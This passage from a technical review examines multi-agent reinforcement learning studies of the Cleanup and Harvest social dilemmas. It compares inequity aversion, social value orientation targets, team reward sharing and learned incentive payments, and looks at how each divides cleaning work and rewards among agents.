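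A simpler method, from the same group's earlier paper *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), did at least as well in Cleanup. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus an altruism level times the sum of the logarithms of the others' returns. At level 1, this is the α-fair score with α = 1. The simpler method has no comparable proof, so its success suggests that the choice of objective mattered more in Cleanup than having a proof. The differences between the methods are hard to judge because the published curves show variation within a stretch of training rather than between independent runs.

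### Equal rewards or equal work

None of these formulas includes a term for cleaning. They reward agents for equal or well-spread returns, which a group can achieve without sharing the work, for instance if the harvesters leave apples for a permanent cleaner. Kim and Sycara did not measure how much each agent cleaned, and Xu and colleagues reported only a group total of about 200 cleaning actions per 500-step episode. The similar returns in both studies are therefore consistent with cleaning that was either shared or left to one or a few agents.

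Wei and colleagues did measure work, and their altruism-and-fairness agents shared it reasonably well. But they used only two agents, which is an easy case because each agent has only one possible partner to share with. Mohamed and colleagues provide better evidence because they used five agents in Cleanup and recorded each agent's share of both the apples and the cleaning.

Their inequity-averse agents do not see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to those of the others. It also adds an estimate of the future reward it could expect in the other agent's position. This look-ahead is meant to correct the mistake that made the 2018-style agents starve, because a cleaner beside a newly clean river no longer looks as poor as its recent rewards suggest. The researchers compared these agents with benevolent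 ones, whose intrinsic reward rises with the others' actual rewards.

| Agents | Collective return | Worst-off agent's return | Division of the cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, seeing true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | The two poorest agents do 96% |
| Inequity-averse, with look-ahead | About 1,350 | Close to the average of 270 | Each agent does about a fifth |

The benevolent group collected the most apples, but its richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing. The inequity-averse group collected about 12% fewer apples, but its effective number of cleaners was close to 5, compared with at most about 2.2 in the benevolent group. So a preference that refers only to rewards can lead to equal work. The figures come from averages over the last 20,000 steps of training (20 episodes), so the equal shares of cleaning could come from agents that all clean a little or from agents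 that take turns.

This result depended on agents seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only the 15 by 15 cells around it, as in the 2018 games, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The look-ahead caused this collapse. Agents judged each other's prospects from windows that showed different parts of the map, so they reacted to gaps in prospects that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

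Mohamed and colleagues also tried to make agents take turns in Escape Room, a simpler game where some agents must lose 1 point to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. All the groups that learned to escape left the same agents at the lever in every episode. The researchers then gave agents a record of everyone's estimated returns from past episodes and made further gains worth less to those who had been ahead. This spread the penalty among the agents, but the groups earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because the agents had no way to tell whose turn it was.

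## Agents with different degrees of altruism

In most of the experiments with guilt and envy, all the agents in a group had the same preferences, so chance determined which of them cleaned. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind studied populations of 30 agents in which some were more altruistic than others. In Cleanup, the best mixed populations earned more than three times as much as populations of identical altruists, and divided the reward far more equally. They credited diversity, but these populations also had a different average level of altruism, which may explain most of the improvement.

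### Altruism as an angle

The method borrows a measure from social psychology called social value orientation (SVO), which describes how a person likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. For an agent in a group, the reward angle is

θ = atan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent that has everything is at 0°, one that has exactly as much as the others' average is at 45°, and one that has nothing while others earn is at 90°. The designer gives each agent a target angle and subtracts a penalty for missing it:

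U = r − w × |θ_target − θ|

Here r is the reward from the game and w is the strength of the preference, which was 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in Harvest. As with guilt and envy, the comparison uses smoothed rewards.

Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 4 and the other four agents have smoothed rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 2. The agent's reward angle is atan(2/4) = 26.6°. If its target angle is 75°, it misses by 48.4°, or 0.845 radians, the unit Xiang and colleagues use in the same formula. With a penalty weight of w = 0.1, the agent loses about 0.085 points at that step. It would avoid the penalty only if the others averaged 14.9, or 3.73 times its own reward.

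The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so it stays the same if every agent earns twice as much. An agent with a target of 90° gets more intrinsic reward when it earns little compared with the others, but not when the whole group harvests more. An agent with a target of 0° differs slightly from an ordinary selfish agent because it loses a little reward whenever the others earn any.

Demir and colleagues point out that fines make the angle ambiguous. An agent with 10 points among others who average −10 is at −45°, and so is an agent with −10 points among others who average 10, although the first is far ahead and the second far behind. The preference can also have unintended effects when agents earn different amounts per apple. In Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest, the agents that earned less per apple seem to have aimed their beam mainly at those that earned more, since removing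 a richer rival from play narrows the gap.

### Thirty agents in changing groups

McKee and colleagues used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest whose patches are too far apart to reseed one another. Each episode had five players drawn at random from the 30 agents, so an agent's partners kept changing.

In each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, four with all targets at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's target from a bell curve. They used five averages, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each combination.

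| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch E | Cleanup return | Cleanup E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
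| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

The returns appear to be sums over all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives figures close to the median returns the researchers report for the mixed populations. If so, the best Cleanup populations earned about 65 points per agent.

In HarvestPatch, pure altruists had the highest total return of all, more than twice that of selfish agents, but their equality score was only 0.29. A population of 30 would have that score if about nine agents shared all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. Multiplying return by the equality score puts the altruists last of three groups, at roughly 450, compared with roughly 530 for the selfish agents and 890 for the mixed populations averaging 75°.

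In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75° did best on both measures. The selfish agents' score of 0.16 is a poor measure of how evenly they shared, because their total was below zero and the Gini coefficient is unstable when the total is near zero. The same caution applies to every Cleanup population in the table with a total under 10.

### Givers and takers

The altruists' low equality surprised the researchers. They explain that five agents who all want the others to have the reward cannot all succeed, because at least one has to eat the apples. In the uniform altruistic populations, most agents came to support the group, and a smaller number specialised in taking what the others provided. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut similarly observed in 1978 that in some two-player games, if one player tries to maximise the other's outcome, the other does better by accepting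 than by being equally selfless.

In a group of five, an agent meets its target angle θ_target when its share of the group's total reward is 1/(1 + 4 tan θ_target). At 45° this share is 20%, so all five agents can meet their targets at once. At 75° it is 6.3%, and five such shares add up to only 31% of the reward, so at least one agent must receive more than its target share. At 90° the target share is zero for every agent.

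The penalties also help explain why pure altruists split into extreme roles. Suppose five agents in Cleanup eat a total of 300 apples in 1,000 steps, and their smoothed rewards stay in the same proportions throughout. The table gives each agent's apples minus its penalties, with w = 0.1 and no discounting.

| Target of all five agents | Each agent, if all eat 60 | The taker, if it eats all 300 | Each giver, if the taker eats all 300 |
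|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 60 | 221 | −79 |
| 75° | 8 | 169 | −26 |
| 90° | −19 | 143 | 0 |

With a target of 90°, the givers and the taker are better off with the unequal split than with equal shares. A giver that began to eat would lose about 1.3 points in penalties for each apple, so it has no incentive to change. With a target of 75°, givers that get nothing would be better off sharing, because their target includes a little reward for themselves.

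McKee and colleagues describe the split as a peculiar form of the lazy-agent problem. The usual problem occurs in teams with a common reward. Guo and colleagues explain in *SocialJax* that an agent in such a team can benefit from its teammates' efforts without contributing. In the altruistic populations, some agents instead stopped learning to collect apples and relied on their intrinsic reward. The term "lazy" fits awkwardly in Cleanup, where these agents do the cleaning.

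Such specialists are a problem when groups keep changing. If 6 of 30 agents are takers and the rest only give, about 30% of randomly drawn groups of five contain no taker, and nobody in them eats. McKee and colleagues therefore regard specialisation as a failure to learn a policy that works with different partners. Xiang and colleagues, who trained fixed groups of five, saw it as a strength. Their best Cleanup group had three agents that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate, and they did these jobs better than agents in other groups. Both views are reasonable, because a specialist in a fixed group always has the partners it learned with.

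### Diversity or a different average

In Cleanup, the agents in the best mixed populations had varied targets that averaged 75°, while the uniform altruists all had a target of 90°. The researchers ran uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the experiments don't show what 30 agents with a target of 75° would have done.

The two types of population can be matched at 45°, where the gains from mixing were small. In HarvestPatch, the return rose from 665.9 to 764.1, a difference well within the mixed populations' standard deviation of 236.3, and E fell slightly. In Cleanup, the return rose from 1.1 to 6.3, but both values are close to zero.

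The average target, by contrast, had a large effect among the mixed populations. Their return in Cleanup rose from 6.3 at an average of 45° to 318.5 at 60° and 1938.5 at 75°, although the researchers used the same four standard deviations at each average. The term "mixed" also overstates the variety in these populations. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) reproduces a classification for people that counts anyone above 57.15° as altruistic. By that standard, more than nine in ten agents in a population averaging 75° were altruists.

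McKee and colleagues supported their claim by comparing median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant. But these figures pool populations with very different targets. The uniform group contains only populations at 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed group includes the populations at 60° and 75° that did very well in Cleanup.

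A more direct test is to compare populations with more and less varied targets. In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread had a slightly higher median when the average target was high. In Cleanup, where mixing seemed to help most, the researchers found no significant effect of spread. Diversity may still help, since the widest spread was only twice the narrowest and the altruistic end of the scale stops at 90°.

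The way the researchers chose the penalty weights supports their interpretation. They tested uniform altruistic populations and kept the weights with the highest returns. This should have given the uniform altruists an advantage, but they still did worse than the mixed populations in Cleanup. However, the payoff calculation above suggests that a uniform target of 75° could also have prevented the extreme split, because givers with that target have an incentive to get some apples for themselves.

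### Later tests with uniform groups

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues later ran part of the missing comparison by giving all agents the same target and raising it in steps.

| Target of every agent | Return in Clean Up | Return in Harvest, open map |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 79.71 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 | 68.96 |
| 45° | 50.58 | 68.28 |
| 67.5° | 1060.25 | 238.40 |
| 90° | 1410.53 | 254.54 |

Agents with a uniform target of 67.5° did well in Clean Up, so a high return there does not require diversity. As in the 2020 study, the large improvement came somewhere above 45°. Pure altruists, whose target was 90°, did best, but Guo and colleagues had chosen w for that target, which may have favoured it. They also did not report equality scores for this comparison or test mixed groups. They note that altruistic agents in Harvest may leave apples for others to pick, and that in extreme cases nobody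 picks any.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the comparison between mixed and uniform groups on a small scale. In Cleanup, a mixed group averaging 75° earned clearly more than a uniform group at 30°, although returns were more equal in the uniform group. The two groups again had different averages, but the researchers had searched for the best settings for each type of group, so the result would be evidence for mixing if the search tried high uniform targets thoroughly. In Harvest, the uniform group did slightly better, and mixed groups did best with an average of 15°. A designer would therefore need to choose new targets for each game, unless the agents can learn their own orientations, as in some methods that also let them reward one another.

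Mohamed and colleagues provide better evidence about how uniform groups divide rewards and work. They used a different formula, which adds to an agent's reward its own smoothed reward multiplied by cos θ and the others' average multiplied by sin θ. At 45° the two terms have equal weight, but the formula has no penalty for inequality, so the same angle means something different than in the earlier formula.

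Groups of five with this preference collected 1,405 apples per episode in Clean Up, averaged over eight runs. The poorest agent got about 5, and the two lowest earners did 86% of the cleaning. Groups of seven benevolent agents, which have no target angle, collected 2,609. Two agents ended with nothing while the other five had between 401 and 568 each. In Commons Harvest, one benevolent agent out of seven took about 560 of the group's 657 apples. The split between givers and takers therefore appears with different formulas and training methods.

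As a control, Mohamed and colleagues set the angle to 0°, so that the formula increased an agent's own reward and ignored everyone else's. In Commons Harvest, these agents collected 302 apples and the poorest got 31. Agents that took others' rewards into account collected 744 apples, but the poorest got 3. The poorest agent did better under the control than under any other method, so a relatively high return for the poorest agent in that game is not evidence of altruism.

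### How an agent's target affected its behaviour

McKee and colleagues also studied individual agents in one mixed population per game, chosen at random from those that had done well with an average target of 75°. They recorded 100 episodes of each population. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and each extra degree was associated with about 1.7 more cells of pollution cleaned per episode. These agents were also more likely to go to the river while they could still see apples, which kept the orchard from running out.

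In HarvestPatch, the researchers scored how well each agent abstained from eating the last apple in a patch. An agent scores 1 if it never eats a last apple before the final step, and it loses more the earlier in the episode it eats one. Agents with targets 15° higher scored about 0.1 higher. Agents with higher targets also kept farther from the others, so fewer agents ate from the same patch.

These differences give a mixed group a lasting reason for one agent to clean more than another, which a group of identical agents lacks. An agent's role still partly depends on its group, since an agent with a target of 78° would be the most altruistic member of some groups and the least altruistic of others. Cleaners could also still earn rewards. E was 0.87 in the best Cleanup populations, so at most about 13% of the agents can have earned nothing, as long as no returns were negative.

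*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether different targets also produce different behaviour in games other than Cleanup and Harvest. Three of the games were two-player versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet. Each agent was trained on cos θ times its own reward plus sin θ times the others' average reward.

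Four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° collected clearly different mixtures of tokens, and those with higher angles collected more cooperative mixtures. (A negative angle makes an agent want others to earn less.) Four ordinary selfish agents collected similar mixtures. In a five-player game about eating mushrooms, agents with low angles ate the kinds that benefited only themselves, or a kind that destroyed other mushrooms, while those with high angles ate more of the kinds that benefited the others.

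The researchers then trained a new, selfish agent with each set of partners and tested it with unfamiliar ones. In Chicken, the agent trained with mixed partners learned to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, taking whichever role its partner did not. In Cleanup, an agent with this ability would clean when nobody else does and eat when others are cleaning.

This flexibility did not reliably raise scores, which are scaled so that 1 is the best result of any agent tested. In Stag Hunt, training with mixed partners gave a score of 0.876, compared with 0.856 for training with selfish partners. In Chicken, it gave a lower score, 0.696 compared with 0.745. Most of the strangers in the Chicken tests tended to defect, which left little opportunity to exploit cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a partner that always does the same thing,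 the new agent learned to defect against everyone.

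## Teams that share rewards

A designer can give agents a stake in one another's success by putting them in teams that share rewards. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) tested this with six agents in Cleanup. The agents collected about a third more apples in teams of two or three than when all six shared rewards. The most productive groups had two agents that cleaned and four that picked apples. Their equality scores were high mainly because the researchers calculated them after the agents had shared their rewards.

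### Four ways to divide six agents

Each agent learns from the average reward of its team. The program pools rewards at every step, so when a member of a team of three eats an apple, each member immediately gets a third of a point, even a member at the river. Agents on other teams get nothing. The designer imposes this sharing, whereas in voluntary transfers agents choose what to give.

Radke and colleagues compared four team structures and trained eight groups with each. The agents learned from their own experience and could not communicate. The paper shows rewards only as curves, but Radke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (2023), gives the advantage of the small teams as 33%.

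| Team structure | Usual number of cleaners | Usual number of pickers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 4 | 2 | Baseline |
| Two teams of three | 2 | 4 | 33% above baseline |
| Three teams of two | 2 | 4 | 33% above baseline |
| Six agents on their own | 1 | 5 | Low, since few apples grew |

In two of the eight trials with a single team, three agents cleaned and three picked. In a later experiment, six agents that shared all their rewards averaged 230 points each per episode, so a 33% advantage over that average would be about 306 points.

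The researchers also tried maximum apple growth rates of 2.5%, 10% and 20% instead of the usual 5%, and a version in which apples stopped growing when waste covered 20% of the river instead of 40%. Two cleaners and four pickers remained the best division in all of these.

### Too few cleaners or too many

Without teams, only one agent cleaned, because the others were tempted to free-ride. In a team of six, cleaning is worthwhile because the cleaner gets a sixth of a point for every apple that anyone eats. But a cleaner has little incentive to learn to pick apples. If it goes to the orchard and eats an apple that a teammate would have eaten, its reward stays the same. It gains only if the group eats more in total, which may not happen until it has become good at picking.

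Small teams reduce both problems. A cleaner on a team of two gets half a point for each apple its teammate eats, so it has a reason to keep the river clean. But if both members clean, the team earns nothing, so one of them has a strong incentive to pick. A new picker can also raise its team's reward by taking apples that other teams would have eaten, which it can't do in a team of six.

With three teams of two, the best division of labour leaves one team with no cleaner. Radke and colleagues acknowledge that this team free-rides on the other two. Two teams of three can avoid this if each has one cleaner and two pickers. Rewards were more equal with two teams than with three.

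### Credo

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then let agents share only part of their rewards. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that determine how much it values its own reward, its team's average and the average of the whole group. If an agent belongs to one team, it learns from

Rᵢ(credo) = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × group average

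The weights ψ, φ and ω add up to 1. A credo of (1, 0, 0) makes an agent selfish, (0, 1, 0) makes it share all its rewards with its team, and (0, 0, 1) makes it share them with everyone.

Suppose two agents clean and eat no apples, while the other four eat 450 each. The group average is 300. With a credo of (0.2, 0, 0.8), each picker receives 0.2 × 450 + 0.8 × 300 = 330, and each cleaner receives 0.8 × 300 = 240. The six rewards still add up to 1,800, because sharing only redistributes what the agents earn.

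The researchers tested all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, with three teams of two agents and eight trials per combination. Every agent in a group had the same credo. The table shows average reward per agent over the last quarter of training for the four credos the paper describes in most detail.

| Credo (own, team, everyone) | Average reward | Compared with full sharing | Division of labour in the trial shown |
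|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 230.3 | – | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 305.5 | +33% | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 299.4 | +30% | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 249.8 | +8% | 1 full-time cleaner, 1 part-time |

Two kinds of credo did best. In one, agents shared mostly with everyone but kept a weight of 0.2 on their own reward. In the other, they shared mostly with their teammate. Four credos of the second kind, each with a team weight of at least 0.6, were among the five best of the 21. These included full sharing within the team and some credos with a weight of 0.2 on the agent's own reward, so teammates did not have to be completely aligned to do well. Completely selfish agents earned the least.

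### Why two cleaners and four pickers

Partial sharing works better than full sharing because it gets surplus cleaners to pick apples. In the trial shown for full sharing, four agents cleaned and two ate about 700 apples each, so every agent received about 233 points. If a third agent starts picking and the group still eats 1,400 apples in total, the new picker's reward does not change. With a credo of (0.2, 0, 0.8), the same switch would raise its reward from 187 to 280. The agent would therefore be rewarded for learning to pick even before it is good enough to increase the total.

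Radke and colleagues describe the four-cleaner arrangement as a point where learning gets stuck. They suggest the cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. When six agents pool all their rewards, most of each agent's share depends on what the others did.

The remaining cleaners must also have a reason to keep cleaning. Suppose again that two agents clean and four eat 450 apples each. If one cleaner becomes a picker, the river gets dirtier and the group eats less. The next table shows how far the group's total would have to fall for the switch to leave that agent worse off. It assumes that all five pickers then eat equal amounts and, for credos with a team weight, that the cleaner's teammate is a picker.

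| Credo | Cleaner's reward | Fall in total apples that makes switching a loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | No fall is large enough |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 135 | More than 62.5% |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 180 | More than 50% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 225 | More than 37.5% |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 240 | More than 23% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 300 | Any fall |

When agents put 0.4 of the weight on their own reward, only one team settled on a full-time cleaner and a full-time picker. On another team, one agent sometimes cleaned but also picked apples, relying on the other team's cleaner. The group earned about 17% less than with a credo of (0.2, 0.8, 0), but that loss is too small to deter an agent that keeps a large part of the reward from the apples it eats.

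There is less evidence about roles than about rewards. Because an agent's number does not identify the same agent across trials, the researchers showed only one trial for each setting, chosen to represent the most common outcome. They could have ranked the agents in each trial by how much they cleaned and averaged the results for each rank across trials, which would have shown how consistent the division of roles was.

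The single trials also differ from the averages. The credo paper describes pickers that ate about 600 apples each in both successful settings. Four such pickers would give the group an average of 400, well above the reported 305.5 and 299.4. If the other two agents did almost nothing except clean and nobody was fined much, these apple counts cannot be typical of all eight trials.

### Equal after sharing

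Radke and colleagues mapped the equality score for all 21 credos and found that the most productive ones also had high equality. Full sharing with everyone scored 1, and both kinds of successful credo scored higher than selfishness. However, the formula uses each agent's reward after sharing, not the apples it ate. The 2022 study also used rewards after sharing, so a single team of six scores 1 "by definition". A score based on apples eaten would be lower when two agents eat nearly all of them.

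The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. The table compares the two ways of calculating E for simplified groups in which cleaners eat nothing and pickers eat equal amounts.

| How agents share | Cleaners and pickers | E from apples eaten | E after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with everyone | 4 and 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Everything within two teams of three, one cleaner each | 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
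| Everything within three teams of two, one team without a cleaner | 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Credo (0.2, 0.8, 0), same three teams | 2 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Full sharing has the highest score after rewards are shared and the lowest before. When agents share only with the whole group, the Gini coefficient after sharing is the coefficient for apples multiplied by the self-interest weight ψ. With ψ = 0.2, E would be 0.83 even if one agent ate every apple.

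Neither version of the score measures work. If the cleaners in each group divide the work equally, the workload Gini is 0.33 with four cleaners and 0.67 with two, so the more productive groups leave the cleaning to fewer agents. Radke and colleagues regard this specialisation as a benefit, since teams need members to fill different roles. The score after sharing is a fair measure of income if the designer actually gives the cleaners their share. It is not comparable with scores based on the apples each agent collects, and it does not show whether agents would choose to share.

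### How large a team should be

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, offer an explanation for the advantage of small teams. An agent is more likely to learn to clean if it often receives a reward while cleaning, and more teammates make this more likely. If each teammate independently fails to eat on a given step with probability ζ, the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 members eats is

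1 − ζ^(n − 1)

If each teammate independently eats an apple on one step in ten, an agent at the river receives some reward on 10% of steps with one teammate and on 41% with five.

But a larger team also makes rewards less informative. When an agent in a team of n eats an apple, the team's average reward rises by only 1/n. That average also varies less from step to step as the team grows, so an agent receives similar rewards whatever it does. The researchers proved a result for team size tending to infinity, assuming that teammates' rewards are independent random draws. That assumption fits untrained agents better than specialists, and the result does not predict the best team size for a particular game.

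To test the idea in Cleanup, they put a single team on the map and varied the number of agents. The average reward was highest with two or four agents, half of whom cleaned. With four agents, one cleaner took the upper part of the river and the other took the lower part. With six agents, three cleaned, but two of them covered the same stretch, so the extra cleaner added little.

This comparison changes both group size and team size. Six agents that share one orchard can have a lower average reward than four simply because the apples are divided among more agents. The 2022 experiment is better evidence for small teams, since every structure had six agents. The six agents in the later experiment also consistently split into three cleaners and three pickers, whereas four cleaners had been more common in the earlier one. The exact number of cleaners under full sharing is therefore uncertain,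 but it was above two in both experiments.

### Agents that adjust their own credo

In all these experiments, the designer chose the teams, made them equal in size and fixed the weights in advance. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) let agents change their own weights during training. Each agent had a second learning program that could shift its credo in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes, depending on the reward it had received.

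Agents with different credos need a different sharing rule, because otherwise an agent that contributes nothing could receive as much as the others. Each agent therefore put into the common pool a fraction of its reward equal to the weight it gave the group, and received a share of the pool proportional to that weight. The same rule applied within teams.

All six agents began by sharing all their rewards with everyone. Their average reward ended at 320, 21% higher than the 264 earned by agents that shared this way throughout. Agents that always shared fully with their teammate did better than both. In the one trial shown in detail, three agents cleaned at first, and one of them became a picker in the second half of training. The weights the agents gave to different rewards also diverged. On one team, the cleaner kept a higher weight on the whole group's reward, while the picker kept slightly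 more of its own.

Radke and Tilbury call these results preliminary, and they ran only four trials per setting. Their equality scores again use rewards after sharing. It is also unclear whether such sharing would last, because a picker can raise its immediate reward by putting less into the pool. Radke and Tilbury plan to test agents that start out selfish or with random credos.

### Partial sharing in other experiments

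Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage for partial sharing without teams, in the seven-player Clean Up of *SocialJax*. They varied the weight an agent gave another agent's apple relative to its own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (full sharing). The credo of (0.2, 0, 0.8) corresponds to 0.4 on this scale, since an agent receives 0.333 from its own apple and 0.133 from another agent's.

| Value of another's apple relative to one's own | Return in Clean Up | Return in Harvest, open map |
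|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

In Clean Up, return was highest at 0.5, where it was 84% higher than with full sharing, although results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier, and also mention the lazy-agent problem.

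*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines a related threshold, the "self-interest level", as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while all agents still prefer to cooperate. This threshold describes agents' incentives, not how easily they can learn. In Cleanup, agents that shared more than cooperation required earned less.

On the open Harvest map, by contrast, full sharing gave the highest return. That map has no work to divide, and any remaining self-interest gives agents a reason to take too many apples.

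## Paying the agents that clean

A harvester that pays a cleaner can equalise their incomes without either changing jobs. Radke and colleagues' agents pooled rewards because the designer had put them in teams. Other researchers have let agents choose how much to pay, and several of these methods led one agent to clean while another harvested. It is less certain how much the cleaner earned, because some methods do not deduct payments from the payer's reward.

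### Income before and after payment

Suppose one of two agents cleans throughout an episode while the other eats 100 apples. Their returns are 0 and 100, so G is 0.5, the highest possible value for two agents. If the harvester gives the cleaner 50 of its reward, each has 50 and G falls to 0. One agent still does all the cleaning, so the workload Gini stays at 0.5.

For any payment p between 0 and 100, the Gini coefficient after payment is

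G = |100 − 2p| / 200

A payment of 20 gives G = 0.3. So does a payment of 80, but then the cleaner is the richer agent.

A payment is zero-sum if the payer loses as much as the recipient gains. If the program instead gives the cleaner 50 points without deducting them from the payer, the returns are 100 and 50, and G is 0.17. The group then receives 150 points of reward from 100 apples.

Payments could help in many groups that already produce plenty of apples. In Cleanup, the two poorest agents did 84% of the cleaning with one method that Mohamed and colleagues tested and 100% with another.

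### How LIO agents learn what to pay

The best-known method is LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network, called an incentive function. Its inputs are the agent's observation and the other agents' actions. Its output is a payment to each of the others, which in Cleanup can be up to 2 points per step. Training repeats four steps:

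1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's reward is the apples it eats plus the payments it receives.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase this combined reward.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase the apples it eats itself in the new episode, minus a small charge for the payments it made in the first.

The fourth step combines an estimate of how a slightly larger payment would have changed the other agent's update with an estimate of how that change would affect the number of apples the payer collects. If paying for cleaning makes the other agent clean more, and a cleaner river brings the payer more apples, the payer raises its payment for cleaning.

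An agent with an ordinary "give reward" action has trouble learning to pay others for cleaning. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, but reinforcement learning connects an action only with rewards in the same episode. LIO avoids this problem, but it needs access to the other agents' networks or an estimate of them. In the Escape Room game, agents that estimated one another's policies learned more slowly but still succeeded.

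Yang and colleagues also analysed LIO in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. A player becomes more likely to cooperate once its partner gives it at least 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting. They proved that two LIO agents end up cooperating. Their proof doesn't subtract the rewards from the giver's payoff, but even if it did, a reward between 1 and 2 points for cooperating would benefit both players.

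### Two agents on a small map

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in Cleanup with two agents, on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells. They ran each method five times, with episodes of 50 steps. Each agent saw the whole map but always faced upward, so it could clean only from the river side.

One LIO agent became the cleaner, and the other collected almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Together they collected nearly as many apples as agents under a central controller trained on their joint reward. Selfish agents, selfish agents with a fixed or variable "give reward" action, and the guilt-prone agents from 2018 all did worse. The selfish agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

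The payments did not always depend on useful work. The researchers tested a harvester's incentive function on scripted partners at several points in training. Up to episode 35,000, the harvester paid more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000 it also paid for misses, probably because the partner it trained with had stopped missing.

Later studies of these small maps report conflicting results on how well agents do with and without payments. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) tested selfish agents and its own method, D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) and *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared their own methods with LIO.

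| Study | Map | Selfish agents | LIO | D3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Both | Clean, then compete for apples | Near the maximum | – |
| Gemp and colleagues | Apparently 10 by 10 | Near the maximum | – | Near the maximum |
| Kölle and colleagues | 7 by 7 | Very few apples | One cleans, one eats | – |
| Li and colleagues | 10 by 10 | – | One cleans, one eats | Hardly any cleaning |

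Gemp and colleagues conclude that this version of the game does not distinguish between the methods. If selfish agents can come close to the maximum, a high total for LIO is weak evidence that the payments helped. D3C's opposite results in two studies suggest that performance depends heavily on implementation details.

### Whether the harvester bears the cost

In LIO, the points an agent gives to others are not deducted from the reward that trains its policy. A penalty for giving them applies only when the agent updates its incentive function, and in Cleanup this penalty is one ten-thousandth of the amount given. At the maximum rate of 2 points per step, a harvester could give its partner 100 points in a 50-step episode and incur a penalty equal to the value of 0.01 apples.

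Yang and colleagues argue that training should not penalise the policy for the payments, because the policy doesn't choose them. A larger charge also pushed payments to zero before the agents could learn what the payments achieved. Both reasons concern learning, and neither makes the payment a transfer of income.

The Cleanup results count only apples, so they leave out what the harvester paid and what the cleaner received. By that measure, G must have been close to 0.5. For Escape Room, the researchers plotted rewards after adding payments received and subtracting payments given. The same plot for Cleanup would have shown how much payment narrowed the gap between the two agents' rewards.

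### Gifts that cost the giver

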